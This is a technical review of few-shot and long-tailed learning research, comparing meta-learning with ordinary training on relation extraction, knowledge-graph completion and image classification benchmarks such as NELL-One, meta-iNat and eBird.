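No method did best in every setting, and the highest score was 34.6. On TACRED with one example per relation, MNAV did no better than the baseline that uses only entity types, so there is no sign that it learned anything more specific from that example. With five examples, it scored 17 points above the baseline, which is much better evidence that it used them. On NYT29, however, MNAV's score fell by eight points when it was given four more examples per relation, which is unexpected because the model is supposed to learn from them.

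Across the whole few-shot dataset, 37% of the NYT29 examples are negatives ("none of the above"), compared with 91% for TACRED, although the shares are higher within an episode. The best scores are nevertheless similar, so the high share of negatives is unlikely to be the only difficulty. Alam and colleagues attribute the very low Wikidata scores mainly to obscure entities, citing an estimate that about half of Wikidata's entities belong to the long tail, but they did not compare scores on obscure and well-known entities. The number of relations may also matter, because when there are hundreds of relations, any five cover only a small share of the sentences.

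They also tested GPT-4 on 30 sentences from each collection, giving it descriptions of the relations instead of examples. It scored 67 on TACRED's one-shot episodes. But the soft-matching rules scored 66.7 on the same sentences and only 24.8 in the full test, so the sample was too small or too easy to show much. GPT-4's main error on TACRED and NYT29 was to choose a relation when the right answer was "none of the above".

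Researchers have continued to use these tests. *The Answer Lies Within* (2025) evaluates a method on all three collections without giving it relation names or descriptions. It describes the soft-matching rules as the state of the art on both TACRED and NYT29, although they scored well below MNAV on one-shot NYT29 in the comparison above. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests four language models on Few-Shot TACRED and on a version of FewRel in which 95% of queries are negative. That version uses six FewRel relations, so it reproduces the high proportion of negatives but not the unequal sizes of real relations.

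### Training and testing on different relations

For knowledge graphs there is a more direct test of transfer to rare relations. NELL-One's training and test relations each have between 50 and 500 triples. Huang, Ren and Leskovec (2022), in *Few-shot Relational Reasoning via Connection Subgraph Pretraining*, pointed out that people adding a new relation to a real graph don't have a training set matched to it in this way. Training tasks can be built only from the relations already in the graph.

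They therefore trained on tasks drawn at random from NELL-One's 291 background relations instead of its 51 training relations, and kept the 11 test relations. The methods included MetaR and FSRL, a later method that, like GMatching, ranks candidate pairs by their similarity to the examples. Each task had three examples, and the model ranked the right answer against 50 sampled wrong ones. With such short lists, random ordering would already give an MRR of about 0.09.

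In a separate experiment, they trained on NELL-One's own training relations instead, then also changed the test relations. The table shows the MRR of FSRL and of their own method, CSR.

| Training relations | Test relations | FSRL | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background relations | NELL-One's 11 test relations | 0.490 | 0.577 |
| NELL-One's training relations | NELL-One's 11 test relations | 0.578 | 0.590 |
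| NELL-One's training relations | 10 relations drawn from the background graph | 0.459 | 0.540 |

FSRL's score falls by 0.088 when its training relations no longer come from the same band as the test relations, while CSR's falls by only 0.013. FSRL still keeps about 85% of its score and does far better than chance, so most of what it learned carries over. But a benchmark that draws both sets of relations from the same band overstates how well FSRL would do on a new relation in practice.

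The two FSRL scores are probably comparable, but the paper does not confirm it. The appendix gives one set-up for NELL, with the same public FSRL code, test relations, number of examples and number of wrong answers, but does not describe the matched run separately. With only 11 test relations, a single relation could also account for a change of 0.088.

The background relations also include any with 50 triples or fewer, so the mismatch in the first row is between a set of mixed frequency and a moderately rare one. The mismatch may also have a cause unrelated to frequency. The entity embeddings came from the background graph, so they had already been fitted to the triples in the background training tasks, but not to those of any test relation. FSRL may therefore have learned to rely on the embeddings more than it should.

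The last row shows the reverse direction, in which models train on rare relations and are tested on relations of any frequency. Huang and colleagues present FSRL's fall from 0.578 to 0.459 as evidence that meta-learning suffers when training and test relations differ. Part of the fall may reflect harder test relations, since CSR's score also fell, by 0.050. FSRL's fall was more than twice as large, which supports their interpretation, but the experiment does not test transfer from frequent relations to rare ones.

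### The Connection Subgraph Reasoner

Connection Subgraph Reasoner (CSR) looks for a pattern of facts that connects the two entities in every example. Suppose the examples of an unnamed relation are (chop, kitchen) and (read, library), and the model has to complete (sleep, ?). In the background graph, chopping can be done with a knife, and a knife is located in a kitchen. The same two kinds of link connect reading to a library. They also connect sleeping to a bedroom, through a bed, so CSR gives "bedroom" a high score.

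Real graphs have missing facts, so an exact match would often fail. CSR instead takes the graph $G_i$ around each example pair and gives every link in it a weight between 0 and 1. These weights, $m_i$, are high for links that belong to the pattern the examples share. An encoder $f$ turns each weighted graph into a vector, and the average over the $K$ examples represents the pattern:

$$b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(G_i, m_i)$$

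For a candidate answer, CSR finds the weights $m_q$ that bring the graph $G_q$ around the query pair closest to this pattern, and then computes the score:

$$\text{score} = \cos\left(b,\, f(G_q, m_q)\right)$$

The basic encoder receives the kinds of link but not the identities of the entities, so it cannot memorise that bedrooms are common answers.

The version in the table above learns to find the weights by training on randomly chosen parts of the background graph. It also uses entity embeddings and is trained further on the background tasks. A second version, CSR-OPT, uses no meta-training. Its encoder keeps random weights, and an optimisation procedure searches for the shared pattern separately in each task. CSR-OPT still involves some learning, because it uses relation embeddings and the researchers tuned its settings on the validation relations.

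On NELL, CSR-OPT had an MRR of 0.463. MetaR and FSRL, trained on the background relations, scored only slightly higher, at 0.471 and 0.490. FSRL led CSR-OPT by 0.027 with background training, but by 0.115 when trained on NELL-One's own training relations. If the runs are comparable, about three quarters of the advantage of meta-training came from training on relations in the same band as the test relations.

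Results on the other two graphs were less consistent. On FB15K-237, a much denser graph, MetaR reached 0.805 and CSR-OPT only 0.619. Huang and colleagues suggest that entity embeddings capture most of the useful structure in a dense graph. On ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, CSR-OPT scored 0.559, compared with 0.318 for MetaR and 0.577 for FSRL. However, that test had only two relations.

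Searching for a shared pattern also explains less of CSR's success than the method's design suggests. Without entity embeddings or further training, the learned version scored 0.466 on NELL. It still scored 0.420 when it compared the whole surroundings of each pair instead of searching for a shared pattern.

### New entities

New relations often involve entities that are also new to the graph. To recreate this situation, Huang and colleagues removed every entity in the test tasks, along with its immediate neighbours, from the training graph. At test time they restored the facts about these entities, but the embedding-based methods had only random embeddings for them. For MetaR and FSRL, the paper reports whichever result was better, with or without entity embeddings.

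| Method | NELL, known entities | NELL, new entities |
|---|---|---|
| MetaR | 0.471 | 0.353 |
| FSRL | 0.490 | 0.180 |
| CSR-OPT | 0.463 | 0.425 |
| CSR | 0.577 | 0.511 |

FSRL lost more than 60% of its score, while CSR lost 11%. CSR without entity embeddings scored 0.511 with both known and new entities, so the second test was apparently no harder for a model that does not rely on such embeddings, although the smaller training graph and smaller set of queries could have made it harder for every method. FSRL's score with known entities evidently depended mostly on what it had learned about those entities, which fits the experiments in which MetaR kept much of its score without any examples. For a rare relation between obscure entities, the score with new entities may be the better guide to performance.

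### meta-iNat

In image classification, Wertheimer and Hariharan built a benchmark called meta-iNat from 1,135 animal species in iNaturalist's data. They randomly assigned 80% of the species to training and kept the rest, about 227, for testing. One fifth of the pictures of each test species serve as labelled examples and the others as queries. The model must choose among all the test species at once, and some species have many times more examples than others.

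Like NELL-One, the benchmark leaves out the far end of the tail. Wertheimer and Hariharan aimed for roughly 10 to 200 labelled pictures per species, because they considered smaller classes unnecessarily small. They split the species between training and testing at random, so the training species are on average as common as the test species. So although the test is realistic in its unequal class sizes and similar-looking classes, it does not measure transfer from common species to rare ones.

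They tried prototypical networks with three changes. The first was leave-one-out training, in which every picture serves as both a support example and a query. The program removes a picture from its own class's prototype before classifying it. If a class has $p$ pictures with average $c$, the prototype for a picture with embedding $v$ becomes

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\left(c - \frac{v}{p}\right)$$

For example, if two herons are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the first heron's prototype is the other's position, (2, 0). This allows training with larger support sets without running out of memory.

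The second change separated the animal from its background, guided by boxes drawn around the animal in 10% of the example pictures. The third, covariance pooling, also records how strongly pairs of features occur together, which gives much more detailed prototypes. The table shows both the average accuracy over pictures and the average over species.

| Method | Average over pictures | Average over species |
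|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained only on the test species' examples | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Transfer learning | 17.4% | 17.6% |
| Prototypical network | 16.1% | 17.6% |
| With leave-one-out training | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| With localisation as well | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| With covariance pooling as well | 35.5% | 31.7% |

Transfer learning here means training an ordinary classifier on the training species and then retraining only its last layer on the test species. It did as well as the prototypical network, so episodic training gave no advantage. The two methods also handled small classes about equally well, since neither lost accuracy when every species was weighted equally. The classifier trained from scratch did lose accuracy, scoring about half as high on this second measure.

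The three changes together doubled the prototypical network's accuracy, but they did not help all species equally. Covariance pooling added 9.3 points to accuracy averaged over pictures but only 5.4 to accuracy averaged over species. Wertheimer and Hariharan found that it helped large classes most and lowered accuracy on some small ones, probably because a few pictures are not enough to estimate such detailed prototypes. So a method can make large gains on a long-tailed test mostly by improving on the more common classes.

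A harder version of the benchmark trained models on birds, mammals, fish and other animals, and tested them on all 354 insect and arachnid species. Accuracy averaged over species fell from 17.6% to 6.3% for the prototypical network and from 17.6% to 6.2% for transfer learning. The larger number of test species must account for some of the drop, but the main reason is probably that the animals were unfamiliar. With all three changes, accuracy was 17.3%.

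Prototypical networks did much better than transfer learning when both used features from ResNet-50, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. Their accuracy, averaged over species, was 35.6%, against 18.7% for the better form of transfer learning. But the comparison was unequal, because the prototypical networks' upper layers were trained on meta-iNat's roughly 900 training species, whereas transfer learning went straight from ImageNet to the test species. The prototypical networks' advantage may come from having seen many more animals rather than from episodic training.

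Wertheimer and Hariharan also tried their changes on a version of miniImageNet. Leave-one-out training, which had added about four points on meta-iNat, lowered one-shot accuracy from 50.0% to 47.7% because the network overfitted the smaller set of training classes. A researcher who used only the standard benchmark would have rejected a change that helps on long-tailed data.

### Pre-training on another domain

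The drop in performance on insects suggests that similarity between training and test classes matters a great deal. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including handwritten characters, music notation, medical scans and everyday photographs. They compared three kinds of few-shot model after training on other classes from the same dataset, after training on another dataset, and with no training beyond the support examples.

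Training on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 percentage points over no prior training, compared with 23.8 points for training on a different dataset. Few-shot methods are usually trained and tested on the same dataset, so familiar-looking pictures give them an average advantage of nearly ten points even though the test classes are new.

The size of this advantage varied widely. On miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, another set of everyday photographs, it was only two to three points. The researchers shrank every picture to 40 × 40 pixels so that all the datasets could share one network, which may have removed details that matter in photographs. In 20-way tests, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy on both photograph collections.

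They also retrained each model briefly on the support examples before testing it. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 points when the model had first been trained on a different dataset, but by only 1.4 points when it had been trained on the same one. With the same dataset and a single example per class, retraining slightly lowered accuracy. A model already trained on similar pictures has little left to learn from the support examples, so standard benchmarks are poorly suited to comparing how well methods learn from them.

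Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the advantage of familiar pictures an optimistic bias, because a new application may have no large labelled dataset of the same kind. This concern applies to a new type of medical scan, but less to a rare gull, because a catalogue of birds already contains plenty of pictures of common gulls that a model may fairly use. Training within the domain is realistic for such a class as long as the training classes are the common ones, but this study did not vary how common they were.

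Training on a different dataset from the one used for testing can sometimes give better results. On Omniglot, in 20-way tests with five examples, training on other Omniglot characters gave 61.7% accuracy, while training on other datasets gave between 45.5% and 72.6%. Omniglot has only 20 pictures of each character, and one of the other handwriting datasets has ten times as many pictures in total, so a larger set of somewhat different classes may have been more useful than a small set of very similar ones.

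## Experiments that vary how common the training classes are

Researchers can also find out what frequent classes contribute by keeping the test fixed and changing only how many training examples each class has. If adding pictures of common birds raises accuracy on rare birds, the network must have learned something from the common birds that helps it recognise the rare ones.

Some of these experiments test the model on the rare classes. Others make classes rare only in training and test on new classes, so they show how uneven data affect meta-training but not how well the model recognises a rare class.

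### Adding pictures of common birds

Van Horn and Perona ran an early experiment of this kind on eBird photographs. They first trained on 10 pictures of each of 1,000 species and tested on 30 of each, which gave an average accuracy of 33.2%. They then made 10 or 100 of the species common by adding training pictures, and left the others with 10 training pictures each.

| Common species | Pictures of each | Accuracy on common species | Accuracy on rare species | Accuracy on rare species, common ones excluded as answers |
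|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 24.7% | 33.2% | 33.4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 89.3% | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 94.7% | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 25.8% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 86.1% | 38.6% | 50.9% |

Adding almost 100,000 pictures of 10 species raised accuracy on the other 990 by only 1.6 points. When the rare species had 100 pictures each, the same addition lowered accuracy on them from 71.6% to 71.0%. Van Horn and Perona concluded that transfer between classes was negligible.

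They also built four datasets that followed the curve they had fitted to eBird's counts. For each, they trained one model on all the species and another on only the rare species. The second model did better on the rare species on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 3.3 points.

The experiment involved no meta-learning. The rare species were in the training data, and the network learned them in the ordinary way. It had also trained on ImageNet before the eBird pictures, so it already had general features for telling objects apart and had less to learn from the common birds.

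### Better features but biased answers

The last column of the table shows accuracy when Van Horn and Perona tested only on rare species and excluded the common species from the possible answers. In this test, making 100 species common raises accuracy on the rare ones from 35.0% to 50.9%. The features had become much better at distinguishing rare birds, but when the common species were available as answers, the model predicted them too often and most of the gain disappeared. The researchers acknowledge this in a supplementary table, but their main text attributes the poor result to a lack of transfer.

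The comparison with the model trained only on rare species has the same problem. That model chose only among rare species, which is an easier task. When the model trained on all species also chose only among the rare ones, it scored higher on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 7.5 points.

An identification app has to consider every species, so the benefit is of little use until the app's answers are corrected. Drawing all species equally often in training did not correct them. With 100 common species, accuracy on the rare ones was 33.5%, compared with 38.6% when training drew pictures at their natural frequencies. Retraining only the final classifier may work better. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that this adds about five points on the rarest classes of CIFAR100-LT, at imbalance ratios of 50, 100 and 200.

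### More pictures or more species

The two largest additions in the eBird table contain nearly the same number of pictures. Taking 10 species from 10 to 10,000 pictures each adds 99,900, and taking 100 species from 10 to 1,000 each adds 99,000. When common species are excluded as answers, the first addition raises accuracy on the rare species by 4.4 points and the second by 15.9. The gain was more than three times as large when the pictures covered ten times as many species. This fits the bound by Galanti and colleagues, in which the number of training classes limits what a network can learn for new ones.

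Training on rare species can also improve accuracy on common ones. A model trained only on 10 common species, with 1,000 pictures each, was right 88.6% of the time. Adding 990 rare species to the training data, with 10 pictures each, raised this to 91.3% when the model still chose only among the 10 common species. The benefit disappeared once the common species had more than about ten times as many pictures in total as the rare ones.

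A long tail is an inefficient way to distribute a fixed number of pictures. Van Horn and Perona got an average error of 48.6% with their largest dataset, which had 550,692 pictures of 2,215 species. They estimated that the same number of pictures spread evenly would have given about 27%.

Sbai, Couprie and Aubry (2020), in *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification*, studied the trade-off between having more training classes and having more pictures per class when the test classes are new. They kept the test classes fixed and built training sets from a pool of 6,000 ImageNet classes. For a given total number of pictures, the best training set usually had only about 60 per class, a tenth of the number in miniImageNet. Many moderately rare classes may therefore be better for training than a few very common ones, although these experiments changed the size of all the classes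 together instead of making only some of them rare.

The choice of training classes mattered even more. In 5-way 5-shot tests on birds, a prototypical network reached 87.8% accuracy after training on 5,885 pictures of other bird species, but 52.5% after training on 38,400 pictures of randomly chosen classes. Training on 6.8 million pictures of 5,704 classes gave only 68.6%, though Sbai and colleagues had removed the classes closest to the test birds from that collection.

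### Uneven data in meta-training

Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2021), in *How Sensitive Are Meta-Learners to Dataset Imbalance?*, trained meta-learners on classes of unequal size. Benchmarks such as meta-iNat already have unequal classes but lack a balanced version of the same total size for comparison, so the researchers made their own datasets. The balanced version and the main imbalanced version each had 19,200 images from miniImageNet's 64 training classes. Every class in the balanced version had 300 images, while in the imbalanced version half the classes had 570 and half had 30. Training and testing both used standard 5-way 5-shot episodes.

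Uneven training data lowered the accuracy of ten methods by an average of 3.1 points on new miniImageNet classes and 1.6 points on 50 bird species from another dataset. Ochal and colleagues concluded that meta-learners are robust to it and called this an implicit strength of meta-learning.

They also tested a long-tailed training set of 900 ImageNet classes with between 20 and 1,300 pictures each, an imbalance ratio of 65, and compared it with the same classes at 137 pictures each. Their longer study, *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance* (Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2021), extends this test to more methods. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost compared with balanced training. Ordinary pre-training is the kind of transfer learning tested on meta-iNat. SimpleShot also starts from an ordinary classifier but assigns queries to the nearest prototype.

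| Method | Half the classes rare, miniImageNet test | Long tail, ImageNet test | 22 random classes rare, bird test | 22 animal classes rare, bird test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| SimpleShot | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Matching networks | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Prototypical networks | 3.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| MAML | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.7 to 0.9 points, so the smallest differences mean little. But in the first two columns, the meta-learners clearly lose more accuracy than the methods based on ordinary training. Prototypical networks led ordinary pre-training by 5.4 points with balanced data from the 900 classes, but trailed it by 0.8 points with the long tail.

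The likely cause is that episodes draw every class equally often, and Ochal and colleagues suggest that the network overfits the few pictures of the rare classes. When half the classes have 30 pictures and half have 570, each picture from a rare class appears 19 times as often as one from a common class. Ordinary training draws pictures instead of classes, so the rare half makes up only 5% of the training pictures.

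The order reverses in the last column, where Ochal and colleagues cut all 22 animal classes to 25 pictures each, gave the other 42 classes 444 each, and tested on birds. Ordinary pre-training lost 3.8 points, far more than when 22 randomly chosen classes were rare. Prototypical networks lost 2.0, little more than with the random classes. The researchers take this as a sign that meta-learners cope better with unfamiliar test classes.

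The way episodes draw classes could also explain this result. Animals made up 34% of the classes but only 3% of the pictures. Episodes drew classes equally often, so a meta-learner trained on animals regularly while an ordinary classifier trained on very few. Training an ordinary classifier with classes drawn equally often would help separate the two explanations. The advantage also did not hold for every meta-learner, as a prototypical network trained on 20-way episodes lost 4.9 points in the same test.

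The effect of uneven data also depends on the type of network. Rangwani reports that vision transformers match convolutional networks on balanced data but do far worse on long-tailed data when trained from scratch, because they overfit the rare classes. Ochal and colleagues used only convolutional networks.

None of these figures measures accuracy on a rare class. The classes that the researchers had made rare appeared only in training, while the test classes were all new, with five examples of each per episode. Ochal and colleagues mention this limitation and expect that uneven data would also affect accuracy on the training classes. Van Horn and Perona did test rare classes, but without meta-learning, so neither experiment shows whether a meta-learner transfers what it learns from common classes to rare ones.

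### Uneven support sets

Classes can also be uneven within an episode. Ochal and colleagues took models trained on episodes with five examples per class and tested them on episodes in which each class had a random number of examples from one to nine, with the queries still balanced. Methods that compare embeddings lost 8.4 points on average, and methods that take gradient steps on the support set lost 12.6.

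Prototypical networks have no built-in preference for large classes, but they end up with one. Suppose the pictures of each class scatter around the class average with variance $\sigma^2$. A prototype averaged from $K$ examples misses the true average by an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2/K$, so the expected squared distance from a query to its own prototype is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

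The expected squared distance from a query to its own class's prototype is $2\sigma^2$ for a class with one example and $1.11\sigma^2$ for a class with nine. If the averages of the two classes are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the expected squared distance from a query in the one-example class to the nine-example prototype is $\Delta^2 + 1.11\sigma^2$. The wrong prototype is therefore nearer on average whenever $\Delta$ is less than about $0.94\sigma$. If both classes had the same number of examples, the $\sigma^2$ terms would cancel and the right prototype would be nearer on average.

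The cause is simpler in MAML. A class that supplies one of 25 support examples contributes only one of the 25 terms in the inner loss, so the gradient step mostly reduces the loss on the other classes.

As with the rare birds, the methods assign most queries from the smallest class to larger classes. In episodes whose five classes had one, three, five, seven and nine examples, prototypical networks recognised 84% of the queries from the largest class and 3% of those from the smallest. MAML recognised 85% and 0%. DKT, which uses a statistical model whose confidence depends on the number of examples, did best on the smallest class but still recognised only 22% of its queries.

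If training should match the test, then training on episodes with uneven class sizes should help. Ochal and colleagues therefore retrained the models on episodes with one to nine examples per class. They also tried a standard remedy at test time, over-sampling, which repeats examples of the smaller classes until all classes are the same size. The version shown here also randomly crops, flips and recolours the copies. The table includes relation networks, which compare a query with a prototype using a second learned network.

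| Method | Equal support sets | Uneven support sets | Uneven, after training on uneven episodes | Uneven, with over-sampling at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 62.7% | 49.7% | – | 58.0% |
| Matching networks | 62.3% | 57.3% | 54.8% | 58.6% |
| Prototypical networks | 64.4% | 55.5% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| Relation networks | 64.8% | 58.9% | 61.3% | 60.5% |
| MAML | 61.8% | 50.8% | 43.1% | 58.2% |

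Training on imbalanced episodes helped relation networks but made the other three meta-learners worse. Across the whole study, it improved five of nine meta-learning methods on such episodes, but usually made them less accurate on balanced ones. One possible reason for these mixed results is that imbalanced episodes vary so much. There are 59,049 ways to give five classes between one and nine examples each, so each combination appears less than twice on average in 100,000 training episodes. But training some of the models for five times as long did not improve them significantly.

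Over-sampling with altered copies raised accuracy for every method in the table, and it recovered about two thirds of the accuracy MAML had lost. With exact copies, MAML reached only 55.0% and prototypical networks fell to 52.4%, below their score with no remedy. Exact copies add no information to an average, and copying only some examples can distort it.

Ochal and colleagues stress that imbalance within an episode harms performance far more than imbalance in the training data, even at a lower imbalance ratio. But the two cases also differ greatly in absolute numbers. A rare class in their imbalanced version of miniImageNet still has at least 25 images, while a class in an imbalanced episode may have only one. With larger support sets, averaging 15 or 25 examples per class, the gap between balanced and imbalanced episodes was smaller but still significant.

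### Uneven data and vision-language models

Recent work on vision-language models offers a partial comparison. Models such as CLIP learn from pictures paired with text, and can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted CLIP to ImageNet with six versions of prompt tuning, which learns a few extra inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the balanced training set, every ImageNet class had 16 pictures. In the most uneven one, class sizes ranged from 16 pictures down to about one.

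On ten other datasets, uneven training lowered average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the method. MaPLe, for example, fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. These losses are similar to the average losses in the miniImageNet experiments. But Guo and colleagues made classes rare by removing pictures without adding any elsewhere. This left about a third of the pictures, so some of the drop may come from having less data.

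MaPLe's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 68.3% on ImageNet itself, where the test included the rare training classes. That drop was hardly larger than on the other datasets. The 68.3% is an average over common and rare classes, and CLIP's pretraining data probably included many pictures of both.

Uneven support sets are still a problem for these models. In *PRiSM* (2026), the ProKeR method scored 84.6% with 4 shots and 83.7% with 16 when the support sets were severely uneven, so more examples made it slightly worse. Correcting the class prototypes raised the 4-shot score by 1.7 points and the 16-shot score by 3.6. The larger gain at 16 shots suggests that the bias grows with the size of the support set.

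### Entities with few facts

Entities in a knowledge graph also have a long tail, since most appear in only a few triples. In *Learning to Extrapolate Knowledge*, Baek, Lee and Hwang (2020) trained a Graph Extrapolation Network (GEN) to handle new entities with one or three known triples. GEN computes a new entity's embedding from the relations and entities in those triples. In each training episode, they treated some existing entities as new. A second version, T-GEN, also passes information between new entities.

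Training on tasks that resemble the test made a large difference. MetaR usually trains on new relations between known entities. Trained that way and given one triple for each new entity, it had an MRR of 0.076 on the graph FB15k-237. When Baek and colleagues trained it on simulated new entities instead, its MRR was 0.294. GEN reached 0.348 and T-GEN 0.367.

To transfer knowledge from well-connected entities to sparse ones, they began training with large support sets and gradually made them smaller. If the test gives $K$ triples per entity, the number at training step $i$ out of $I$ is

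$$K_i = \left\lfloor \log_2 \frac{I}{i} \right\rfloor + K$$

For example, with 10,000 steps and $K = 1$, an episode gives 14 triples per entity at the first step, seven at step 100 and three at step 2,500. From just after the halfway point, every episode gives one triple per entity, the same number as in the test.

This schedule raised the MRR in all eight comparisons (two versions of the model, two graphs, and one or three triples), but only by 0.001 to 0.009. Baek and colleagues suggest that it helps most when each entity has a single triple. This was true of T-GEN, which gained 0.005 and 0.009 on the two graphs with one triple and 0.001 on each with three, but the basic version gained slightly more with three triples than with one.

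This is weak evidence that knowledge transfers from well-connected entities to sparse ones, because the gains are tiny and the schedule changes how many triples the model may use for each entity, not which entities it trains on. Another of their experiments found a larger effect in the opposite direction. When T-GEN was tested with one triple per entity, its MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.346 if it had trained with three triples per entity throughout, compared with 0.367 if it had trained with one. This drop of 0.021 is about four times the gain from the schedule on the same test.

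The test entities were not the rarest ones either, because Baek and colleagues needed triples left over as queries. They chose entities with at least 10 triples on FB15k-237 and at least seven on NELL-995. They also tried WN18RR, a graph of word meanings whose standard test data already contain some new entities. Most of those had only one triple, so only 16 triples remained as queries. GEN ranked the right answer first for two of them.

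## Meta-learning compared with ordinary training

Methods that use meta-learning usually differ from ordinary training in other ways. They may correct for class size or use more training data, and either change could produce gains that researchers attribute to learning from many tasks. On meta-iNat, prototypical networks did no better than transfer learning. They also fell slightly behind ordinary pre-training when Ochal and colleagues trained both on long-tailed data. For a fair comparison, both methods need the same data, network and corrections.

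### MetaModelNet

Wang, Ramanan and Hebert (2017), in *Learning to Model the Tail*, designed a meta-learner called MetaModelNet for long-tailed data. The last layer of an image classifier has a list of weights for each class. The classifier multiplies a picture's features by these weights and adds up the results to get the class's score. If a class has only one training picture, its weights are usually poor. MetaModelNet learns from larger classes how the weights change as a class gains training pictures, and applies the same kind of change to the weights of smaller classes.

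Take living rooms, which have many pictures. The researchers train the classifier on all the pictures and record the living-room weights, $\theta^*$. They then train it on only $k$ pictures per class, record the weights $\theta$, and repeat this with hundreds of random draws. A network $F$ learns to turn each $\theta$ into $\theta^*$ by minimising

$$\sum_{\theta}\left(\|F(\theta)-\theta^*\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{(x,y)} \text{loss}\left(g(x; F(\theta)),\, y\right)\right)$$

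The first term measures how far the predicted weights are from the well-trained ones. The second measures how badly a classifier $g$ with the predicted weights does on real pictures $x$ with labels $y$, and $\lambda$ balances the two. After training, $F$ can take the weights of a class with few pictures, such as libraries, and predict what they would be with many.

The right correction depends on how many pictures a class has, so MetaModelNet is a chain of blocks for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 pictures. Each block adds a correction that turns weights learned from $k$ pictures into weights like those learned from $2k$. A class with four pictures enters at the third block and passes through the rest. Training starts at the end of the chain with the 64-picture block, which is trained only on classes with more than 128 pictures. The one-picture block is trained on every class with more than two,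 so the correction for the rarest classes comes partly from other rare classes.

Wang and colleagues compared meta-learning with ordinary training on a long-tailed version of the scene dataset SUN-397, with between one and 1,132 training images per class. All methods used the same frozen features from a network trained on ImageNet and changed only the classifier. Average accuracy over the classes was 48.0% with ordinary training, 52.6% with over-sampling of rare classes and 57.3% with MetaModelNet, their meta-learning method. Over-sampling achieved about half of MetaModelNet's gain without meta-learning. An older method, which learns a single correction for all class sizes, reached 54.7%.

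Wang and colleagues plot the change in accuracy for each class and report large gains in the tail, but they give no averages by frequency band. They trained the whole network from scratch on long-tailed versions of two larger collections. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 30.7% on Places and from 68.9% to 73.5% on ImageNet, though ordinary training was the only baseline.

MetaModelNet learned, among other things, to lengthen the weights of classes with few examples. Weights learned from one picture had an average length of 0.53 before its corrections and 1.36 after. Longer weights give larger scores, so this change alone makes the classifier choose rare classes more often. Suppose a picture of a rare class has features of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its own class's weights and 0.4 to those of a common class. If the weights have lengths 0.53 and 1.36, the scores are 0.42 and 0.54,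 and the classifier wrongly picks the common class. With equal lengths, it would pick the rare one. The lengths can be corrected without a network trained to predict how a class's weights change as examples are added.

### HTTN

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Head Label Help for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Text Classification*, applied a similar idea to documents that can each have several labels. Their Head-to-Tail Network (HTTN) first trains a text encoder and a classifier on the common labels only. For each common label, it averages the embeddings of a few documents to get a prototype $p$, as a prototypical network does. It then learns one matrix $W$ that turns these prototypes into the labels' trained classifier weights $m$:

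$$\min_W \sum_{j} \|m_j - W p_j\|^2$$

For a rare label, HTTN averages the few available documents, mixes in the prototypes of similar common labels, and multiplies the result by $W$. This gives the rare label a classifier without training on that label. An ensemble version does this 30 times with different draws of documents.

The table shows F1 over all labels. AAPD contains abstracts of academic papers, RCV1 contains news stories, and EUR-Lex contains legal documents. BBN is a network that does not use meta-learning. It has one branch for ordinary sampling and another that favours rare classes.

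| Method | AAPD | RCV1 | EUR-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all labels | 63.9 | 75.2 | 52.5 |
| BBN | 66.7 | 78.7 | 41.0 |
| HTTN | 68.1 | 76.9 | 53.7 |
| HTTN, ensemble | 69.3 | 77.7 | – |

HTTN beats ordinary training on all three collections but loses to BBN on RCV1. The paper also reports no averages by frequency band. A plot of RCV1's rare labels shows the clearest benefit. On four labels with two to six training documents each, ordinary training and BBN have an F1 of zero, while HTTN gets some documents right.

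Xiao and colleagues also found that HTTN did better when they treated fewer labels as rare, and concluded that HTTN learns more when there are more common labels. But the classifier trains directly on any label moved from the rare group to the common group, which could raise the score by itself. The mapping has little to learn from in any case. On AAPD, there are at most 45 common labels for fitting the 16,384 entries of $W$. Drawing new documents gives more prototypes but no new target weights.

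### Rebalancing only the classifier

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, proposed a simpler way to correct the bias towards common classes. They train the whole network on the long-tailed data in the ordinary way, then freeze the features and rebalance only the classifier. One version retrains the classifier with all classes drawn equally often. Another, τ-norm, does no further training and just rescales each class's weights:

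$$\tilde{\theta} = \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|^{\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the weights don't change, and at $\tau = 1$ they all have the same length. In the example above, $\tau = 0.5$ is enough, since it changes the two scores to 0.58 and 0.47. MetaModelNet came out before τ-norm, so Wang and colleagues could not check how much of its gain this rescaling would have given.

The reasoning behind the two stages is that common classes supply most of the variety a network can learn good features from, while the bias against rare classes is mainly in the classifier. This fits Van Horn and Perona's bird experiment, in which common species improved the features but biased the answers.

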